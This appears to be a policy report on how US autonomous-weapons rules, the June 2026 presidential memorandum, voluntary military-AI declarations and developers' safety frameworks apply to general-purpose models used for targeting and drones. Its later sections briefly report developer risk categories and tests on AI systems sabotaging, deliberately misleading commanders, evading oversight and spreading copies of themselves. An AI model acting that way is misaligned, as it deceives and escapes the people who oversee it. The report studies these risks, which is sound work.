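Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the usual checks. The first approval comes before "formal development", which starts after the department has reduced the main technical risks and reviewed a preliminary design. The second comes before the weapon is fielded, or put into operational use.

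| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations, training and doctrine confirm it |
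| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests assess performance under those conditions |
| Correcting faults | The design minimises failures | The military can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The full legal review is complete |

Before development, the officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, the weapon must break off the attack or ask an operator for further instructions.

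Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
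- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the department to publish them. The waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a different part of the directive.

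Few weapons may have gone through the review. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver.

### What the tests must cover

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo verification, validation, testing and evaluation, even if they are exempt from senior review. Verification checks whether hardware and software meet their specifications, and validation checks whether the product does the job its users need. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still designing the weapon. In operational tests, troops use it in conditions close to combat. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack.

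The directive requires the weapon to work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". For a drone that targets vehicles, realistic conditions might include smoke, fading light, damaged trucks and civilians close by. The general-purpose model's scores in its developer's own tests would be poor evidence that the drone meets this requirement, because they don't show how the model performs with the drone's cameras and software.

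Enemy action is harder to simulate if the model is also publicly available. An enemy usually has to capture an ordinary missile to study its seeker, but it could buy access to a commercial model, or download one with open weights, and test thousands of decoys and paint patterns on it before any fighting starts. The directive counts decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, so testers should cover such attacks, but they would have to assume a much better prepared enemy than usual.

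The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still accomplishes its mission. It sets no numerical thresholds, leaving them to later work by the department's research officials.

Two other requirements are hard to meet with a model that someone else trained. Tests must confirm that the military can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software with new data. If the developer keeps the weights closed, the contractor may be able to change the model's instructions or add a filter, but only the developer can retrain it. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, call for data sources that relevant staff can audit, but developers may treat their training data as a trade secret.

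Under the same principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. This makes sense for a weapon, but it also means that testers who approve a model for recognising tanks don't have to find out what else it can do.

### A model that the vendor keeps updating

After the first round of operational testing, any change to a weapon must undergo "appropriate" checks to ensure that critical safety features still work. A new version of the drone's model would therefore trigger some testing, even if the vendor calls the update minor, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much.

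The directive's detailed rules on retesting suit conventional software better than a large neural network. They depend on "operating states", which for a drone might be patrolling, tracking, attacking and returning. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. An update to the model could leave all these states unchanged and still cause it to mistake more school buses for troop carriers. Testers must also look for "other relevant changes", which allows them to compare the old and new models on the same images, but the directive does not specifically require this.

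An update can also trigger a new senior review if it changes the weapon's "system algorithms" so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. It is unclear whether new weights alone count as a different algorithm. If they always did, and the vendor released a version every two months, the drone would need a new senior review for each release. But if new weights never counted, the drone could be running a model after two years that none of the reviewers had seen.

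The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring a fixed version of the model. That is easy to ensure when the model runs on the drone, but harder when it runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change it without anyone touching the weapon. The directive does not specifically require vendors to announce such changes.

According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment also requires officials to use existing documentation when another service or agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. That is reasonable for a radar that stays the same for years, but with a model, somebody first has to establish that both services are using the same version.

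### Where the directive stops

The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not require a review of a general-purpose model that breaks into enemy networks by itself. It also excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system.

Early research is also largely free of the directive's controls. No senior official has to approve anything until formal development begins. Horowitz says that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experiments, which is slightly too strong because its scope includes the "design" and "development" of weapons. A military laboratory could install a general-purpose model in a drone and let it choose targets on a test range without a senior review. Sending the prototype into combat would be different, because the directive counts operational use as fielding even if the weapon is only a prototype.

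The directive also does not cover models that no weapon programme has adopted, so it does not require anyone to check whether the model behind a chat application for Pentagon office staff could guide a drone.

The directive's most disputed omission is decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered a revision in June 2026, argues that officials apply the directive to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. Such software can already combine sensor data and assign targets, and CSIS expects it will soon select and attack them without an operator. In March 2026 the Pentagon made one such product, the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme central to connecting its forces. CSIS would extend the directive's definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it runs inside a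 munition or commands one from elsewhere.

CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, because it believes Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions, arguing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Critics and defenders of the 2023 version

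Critics and defenders agree that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and objected that the new version kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous. The Arms Control Association thought the Pentagon had clarified the review process to make it easier to get autonomous weapons into service.

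Horowitz would accept much of the second description. He reports that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and he worries that such myths still hold back useful ones. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise presents the revision as a clarification without substantial changes. Horowitz defends the review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to do. A weapon that could not be used within the law of war, for example, would fail. He also thinks the review gives troops more confidence in the weapons that pass.

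This defence makes the directive look easy to comply with, but it also implies that the senior review adds little beyond a second look. A second look could still be valuable if officials reject bad proposals or send them back for more tests. The results of the reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials do this.

There is some evidence on how closely programmes follow the Pentagon's wider AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets and tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

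- Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines.
- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Staffing may be more worrying. In 2023 the division that helps teach these guidelines received permission to hire 10 people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

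### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, gave the department 90 days and called for annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the new memorandum's policy, but the memorandum does not specify how the directive's definitions, approvals or tests should change.

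The "assurance" part of that policy requires all AI that national-security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires the agencies to test it. This covers much more than the directive, because it includes planning tools and targeting lists that are not weapons. "Robustness" also includes performance outside a system's intended conditions, whereas the Pentagon's ethical principles refer to testing within defined uses. If officials follow that definition, they will have to test models on some unfamiliar tasks and in some unfamiliar surroundings.

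The details depend on common test methods, which the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to submit for White House review within 120 days, by 3 October. The Pentagon was to act through the director of the National Security Agency, whose AI Security Center works on protecting AI systems, so the methods may focus more on security than on whether a model can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The memorandum allows classified methods and provides for publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for a test range for national-security AI if Congress funds it.

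The most important provision for vendors requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which military missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can normally do all of this. To comply, the Pentagon might require a copy of the weights on its own computers, or a contract that limits when the vendor may intervene.

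A rule against unannounced changes helps testing because it gives the Pentagon notice that Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee, so testers can examine a new version before it enters a weapon. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for approval before correcting it. Safeguards also pose a difficulty. If a model refuses certain targeting requests, an official could regard the refusal as a way for the vendor to prevent use, although the government may have accepted that behavior when it bought the model.

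Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so it could affect a developer whose only military customer is a drone maker. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year, including for testing and evaluation. The memorandum names no company, but it appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In October 2026, The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

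The Pentagon can use contracts to obtain information from developers it does not regulate. The contract templates in that article, for example, require vendors to document whether their language models meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Pentagon could similarly require vendors to document how well a model identifies targets, but these templates are not designed for that.

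Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as shifting priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the policy into contract terms and thinks the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum orders more testing than the 2023 directive, but it also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". The test methods will largely determine which instruction prevails.

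### No public sign of the new directive

The updated directive was due by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or adopted a new version without releasing it. It is also unclear whether the White House has issued the memorandum's classified annex, which was due on the same date and could alter how the Pentagon handles these weapons without any change to the public text.

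The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon wants it to have some of the powers of a military service. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design and test autonomous weapons, while other combatant commands are expected only to use them. If the new command builds or buys its own drones, a revised directive would need to specify who tests them.

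### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

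The chapter warns that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. The revision also expands the doctrine's material on reducing civilian harm. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision drew on the war with Iran, and the Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multi-year process.

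A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe how the department uses AI now, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it, and Phalanx has been able to attack incoming missiles automatically for more than 40 years. The official may not have regarded Phalanx as AI, and "critical operational decisions" could refer to a commander's decision to switch a weapon on.

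The doctrine and the directive can coexist. If AI initiated an attack while a person only monitored it, the weapon would be autonomous under the directive even if that person could stop it. The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review only when they are used to defend against objects, so an offensive version would need both approvals or a waiver. If the AI only proposed an attack to an officer, the directive might not apply.

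### The Pentagon as the customer

If the ministry in case 2 were the Pentagon, its target-ranking tool would fall outside Directive 3000.09 as long as the tool was separate from any weapon. If the Pentagon built the tool into a missile battery's controls, the battery would probably be a semi-autonomous weapon, and the ranking software would have to go through the directive's tests but would not need a senior review. CSIS's broader definition would not change this result, because the commander still selects the targets.

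The directive also sets no minimum time for the commander's decision. Even if he approved each suggestion within seconds, officials could say that an operator had selected the target. The assurance policy in the June memorandum applies whether or not the tool is part of a weapon, so the Pentagon must test the tool in some way. The test methods may remain classified, so the public may not learn whether they measure how often the model ranks a civilian lorry as a target.

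In case 3, the contractor's drone is an autonomous weapon, and no exemption applies because it is neither defensive nor non-lethal. If the Pentagon pays for its development, the drone needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. If the contractor develops it independently and sells it to the Pentagon finished, it may need only the approval before fielding. Either way, testers have to examine the risk of unintended attacks, so they should find out whether the drone confuses school buses with troop carriers.

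The model's developer has only the duties the contractor passes on from its agreement with the Pentagon, such as giving notice of updates. As under the UN text, the buyer does not have to share its test results with the developer, even if the drone's mistakes come from a weakness that would also affect the developer's other customers.

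## Voluntary commitments on testing military AI

Software that ranks targets for a commander falls outside the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and usually outside the Pentagon's directive. Governments have instead covered it in texts that are not legally binding. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from a group of states led by the United States, sets out how armed forces should develop and use all kinds of AI. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced three more texts since 2023.

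### The Political Declaration and the states behind it

The United States presented the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, on 16 February 2023 and released an updated version that November. It contains ten measures, which Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in a commentary with the same title. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what its drafters meant but not an independent judgement of its value.

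According to the commentary, the Declaration does not change states' legal obligations or add new ones. Endorsing states promise to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. They set no deadline for this, and no outside body checks whether they do it.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023. When the U.S. State Department (2023) launched the Declaration's implementation later that month, 45 states had joined the United States. The total reached 54 by March 2024, and Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, later put it at almost 60, according to DefenseScoop. The endorsers range from the United Kingdom and Japan to Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*,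 from March 2024, lists Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the absentees.

### The measures on testing

The Declaration applies to "military AI capabilities", a much wider category than weapons. Steene and Jenks include decision-support systems, intelligence tools and even payroll software in it.

States should give each of these systems "explicit, well-defined uses" and have it designed for those uses. Steene and Jenks explain that the vaguer the use, the more likely the system is to do something nobody intended. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, said in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that this sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. She gave the example of lawyers who were fined for using ChatGPT to write briefs that cited invented cases.

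This measure is harder to follow for general-purpose models because they have no single intended function. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If staff can use a model on such a network for any task, its use isn't well defined until someone specifies it in writing.

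The next measure calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of a system's safety, security and effectiveness, within its defined uses and over its entire life cycle. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that testing should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm. A ministry could reasonably test target-ranking software far more thoroughly than payroll software. The Declaration doesn't specify a test method or an acceptable error rate.

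For systems that learn or update continuously, states should also make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A commercial model that its developer replaces every few months arguably belongs in this group, although Steene and Jenks discuss only systems that learn by themselves. As under the Pentagon's directive, checking only safety features could miss a loss of accuracy, but the required tests of effectiveness throughout the life cycle should catch it.

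Under the measure on safeguards, states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong. An off switch is of limited use for a ranking tool once a commander has acted on a bad recommendation. A warning that the incoming data differ from the test data would help more.

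Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of all "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks cite the reviews in the Pentagon's directive as an example, but the directive requires them only for certain autonomous weapons. The Declaration's wording also covers a tool that helps a commander choose whom to attack.

Under the measure on international law, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure they use military AI lawfully. Legal reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks say that training in the law of war or a procedure for reporting violations can also be appropriate. A state could therefore follow this measure without legally reviewing its ranking software before using it.

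### Three summits and a shrinking list of signatories

The REAIM summits also cover military AI in general. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. The summits' texts have become more specific about testing each time.

| Summit and text | What it says about testing | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
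| The Hague, February 2023, Call to Action | Adopting AI without enough research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm | More than 50 or more than 60; counts differ | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024, Blueprint for Action | Participants commit to further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing protocols | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026, Pathways to Action | States should build testing into policy, doctrine and procurement, and link each system to the uses for which they have tested it | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

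The REAIM (2023) Call to Action warns about premature adoption of AI, but also warns that armies that adopt it too late may be at a disadvantage. The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action lists decision support in combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. It also stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and experimentation.

The REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action makes the most practical recommendation, which is that armies link every system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". An officer could then see whether anyone has tested the software for the job at hand. The document also recommends legal reviews, incident reporting and involving military personnel in testing, and it asks states to "consider" risk assessments before deployment. It warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them.

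Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 countries, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

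Support fell as the texts became more specific, but the wording may not have been the reason. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the drop to upheaval in US relations with other countries, which made governments wary of signing statements the great powers might oppose. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that the process lost momentum when the organisers postponed the summit from 2025.

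According to RSIS, the 2026 text also leaves out three of the five main recommendations of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up at the first summit. One of the three was a permanent forum for dialogue. States did not announce another summit either, so it is unclear who would ask the 45 signatories whether they have changed their procurement rules.

### Before an army adopts the model

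Under the Declaration, states should apply the measures at relevant stages of a military AI capability's life cycle. For a commercial general-purpose model, that life cycle probably starts when an armed force begins to consider or adapt it for military work. A model on ordinary sale is not a "military AI capability" just because an army might buy it.

All ten measures are addressed to states, not developers, but one could put indirect pressure on a company. Under that measure, defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a military AI capability. A developer may treat these records as trade secrets, a problem that also arises with the similar requirement in the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Declaration gives a ministry that buys the model no right to the records, so the ministry would have to negotiate access, choose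 another model or fall short of the measure.

The REAIM texts do address companies, but ask little of them. The Call to Action acknowledges that most AI development happens in the civilian sector. It calls on the private sector to support responsible military use and encourages companies to share relevant practices, while allowing for national security and commercial secrecy. It doesn't ask companies to test their models for military uses.

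The A Coruña text leaves slightly more room to argue that it applies to developers. It invites stakeholders, including industry, to follow its recommendations "as applicable", and one of these is to promote robust testing. But that recommendation concerns national policies, doctrine and procurement, which developers do not set. Another, for a "responsible by design" approach from the earliest planning stages, could apply to a company that planned a model for military customers, but the company in the four test cases did not. The only design task that the text specifically gives to industry concerns user interfaces and how people and machines work together.

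### Working groups and the halt in 2025

The Declaration's endorsers began with more energy than a voluntary text might lead one to expect. On 19 and 20 March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met near Washington, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). They formed three working groups:

- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which took up defined uses, testing and safeguards.
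- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care.
- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias.

The Pentagon also presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, said the remaining task was to turn high-level principles into benchmarks and metrics that show whether an army follows them. The groups were to work for a year and report to a second conference in 2025.

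But the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe the Declaration's help for less experienced armies as work "previously done", and suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of it. The assurance group does not appear to have published a test standard.

The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it has stopped promoting the Declaration. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) claimed that the country sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejected control by international bodies. When the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that autumn, it cited the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles, and said it welcomed engagement outside the UN. Neither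 statement mentions the Declaration, which would have been an obvious example of such engagement. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration still opposed global standards in June 2026.

National policies that exist because of the Declaration are hard to find. The United States already had most of the relevant ones, and Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles. Hicks said that allies and technology companies were using the Pentagon's tools, and Johnson reported enthusiastic feedback from allies. Both were promoting the tools at the time, and use of a toolkit does not show how well an army tests its systems. A small survey by the Government Accountability Office found that even the Pentagon's own AI projects follow its guidelines unevenly. Some governments may have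 made changes without disclosing them, since each decides what information is "appropriate" to release.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters see voluntary norms as a first step. Steene and Jenks describe the Declaration as the start of a process to develop strong international norms, and CNAS calls it a blueprint for a growing consensus. The REAIM summits give this view some support. RSIS points out that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI to bring ideas from the summits to more states. Widespread practice can also become customary law, but only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to, and a text that expressly adds no obligations is a weak basis for that belief.

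The opposing view is that such initiatives compete with law. According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI noted a concern that processes outside the UN could cause fragmentation and undermine more inclusive efforts. The American vote that autumn is some evidence for this, because the United States cited its own policies in arguing against a UN process. But its delegates also rejected international control of AI in general, and would probably have voted the same way without the Declaration.

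Horowitz and Kahn worry more about a treaty that no longer reflects what armies do. They think armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that the REAIM summits connect them with diplomats who concentrate on restrictions. That is a good reason to continue the summits, particularly for testing, because engineers need to agree on methods before lawyers can write them into a rule. The assurance group could have worked out those methods, and its disappearance weakens the case that voluntary norms are a step toward law, at least on testing.

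### The ministry's target list under the voluntary texts

If the ministry in case 2 belongs to a state that has endorsed the Declaration, it should first define the system's use precisely, for example as ranking military vehicles in open country from drone images. It should then test the system for that use, have a senior official oversee it, and teach commanders when not to trust it. Tests in open country would provide little evidence of how the system performs in a city, so using it there would require a new definition and new tests.

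The texts also address commanders who approve each suggestion within seconds. The Declaration calls for training to reduce automation bias. The A Coruña text adds that decision-support systems should support human judgement without replacing it, and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. A ministry following this guidance would test the software with tired officers under time pressure and count how many wrong suggestions they accept. Neither text prescribes such a test or a minimum time for each decision.

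How much of this a ministry has promised depends on its government. Both the Declaration and the A Coruña text cover British and Japanese ministries. Israel, whose Lavender and Gospel systems are among the best-known examples of this kind of software, was absent from the Declaration in 2024 and from the list for the A Coruña text. The Declaration covers the Pentagon, but the presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives Pentagon officials a stronger reason to test the tool because it is an order.

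The model's developer has made no promise under any of these texts unless it supported one of the REAIM documents. Like the UN text and the Pentagon's directive, they do not require the ministry to share its test results with the developer.

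## What developers and government testers assess in practice

None of the rules on weapons, exports or military AI clearly requires a developer to measure how well its general-purpose model ranks targets or guides an armed drone. Developers and governments could still choose to do so. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the risks they test for and the capability level at which each risk requires new safeguards.

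### Four developers' lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for each major release and sets two thresholds per category, High and Critical. The framework also lists five "research categories" for which OpenAI is still developing tests or accounts of how the harm might happen, including nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to act for long periods without direction. The table of thresholds mentions the military only as a possible victim of hacking.

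Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, after a new model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November account of its safeguards, is organised by the stages of a model's life, from research to public release, rather than by type of weapon.

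Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds.

| Developer, date of current version | Risks with thresholds or a defined risk area | Closest entry to conventional weapons |
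|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | "Weapons development", as one field of automated research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research; evading oversight | None |
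| Meta, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | None |

No developer in the table sets a separate threshold for conventional weapons, targeting or military planning. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the capability levels in its framework as an acceptable risk to release, so a model that is excellent at guiding drones could still pass. The company says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk and that its wider safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

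The lists also affect how well developers protect their models' weights, which matters if a foreign military tries to steal them, as in case 4. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each capability, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For CBRN weapons and cyberattack, the recommended level is meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model very good at cyberattack might interest well-resourced states, but judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Its highest recommended level is for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. The framework has no level for a model's value to an army. Google's actual security may be stronger than these minimums.

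### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic comes closest to a military category with its threshold for automated research. The threshold covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself".

This could cover a model that designs new missiles for a government. It would not cover the help that the private group in case 1 gets with ordinary drones, because the group is not doing the work of a large research team. It would also not cover ranking targets for a commander, as in case 2, because that is not research.

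For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold. It explains that current models are probably strongest in that field, that progress there is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other threats. That is a good reason to test AI research first, but the test can stand in for one of weapons development only if models become good at AI research before they become very useful to weapons engineers. Anthropic will consider the threshold met when its models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or when they seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could greatly help a missile laboratory well before meeting either condition.

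Another Anthropic threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in places where people rely on them heavily. Anthropic expects this to matter mostly inside AI companies at first, and perhaps later inside governments. In a defence ministry, the relevant test would check whether a model deliberately misleads the commander, not whether it makes honest errors such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

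### How OpenAI's criteria treat a drone attack

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how a risk gets onto its list. A tracked category has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them.
3. Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
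4. Net new: the same people could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once the process has begun.

The concert attack that kills 60 people meets most of these criteria. It is plausible and immediate, and evaluators could measure the model's contribution in a human uplift study. It might also be net new, if the group could not have written the flight-control software in 2021. But 60 deaths are far below OpenAI's standard for severity. A swarm that could kill thousands might meet that standard, but OpenAI would still have to decide that frontier AI made such a swarm possible.

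OpenAI's own criteria therefore exclude this attack from its list, independently of any statute. California's law sets its threshold at 51 deaths or serious injuries, so its definition covers much smaller events than OpenAI's does. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many smaller harms.

### What system cards report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and reports the results of safety tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is a 2026 example. It reports tests in the three areas in Meta's framework and concludes that the remaining risk of using Muse Spark in the company's own assistant, Meta AI, is acceptable. A separate part covers content safety and general behaviour.

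Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three areas for the next version, even though Meta offered that version to outside developers and let it operate other software. A military contractor can connect such a model to its own programs for flight control or image analysis.

PropensityBench, an outside benchmark used on Muse Spark, has a similar scope. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, it gives a model simulated tools, some of them dangerous, applies pressure such as a shortage of resources, and records which tools the model chooses. Its 5,874 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself. Muse Spark was less likely to choose harmful actions than current leading models. The benchmark measures what a model tends to do, so a low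 score would not show that the model cannot help with an attack.

Tests on explosives or drones would fit most easily into the content-safety part of a system card, where evaluators would typically ask for bomb-making instructions and count how often the model refuses. The refusal rate is useful, but it does not measure capability. A model that refuses 99 requests out of 100 might give excellent instructions when it does answer, and a defence customer might receive a version that refuses less often.

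### Usage policies

Anthropic assesses what its models can do in areas of catastrophic risk. It leaves many other concerns to its usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model, and to its research on the effects of AI on society.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about permitted uses, including whether a model may be used in an autonomous weapon. Neither side needed test results to take a position, but measuring how often the model would misidentify a target could have informed the argument, since one reason for a ban is that the model is not reliable enough.

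A ban may also make testing seem unnecessary, because no customer is supposed to use the model that way. The private group in case 1 would ignore the ban, so the developer would need to detect and stop the group's use. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry detect violations quickly, but as part of the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. No usage policy would stop a foreign military that had stolen the weights, as in case 4.

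Anthropic has an official who reviews major contracts for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A contract for targeting software could pass that review without a test of the model's targeting ability, because the policy has no capability threshold for targeting.

### The lists came before the laws

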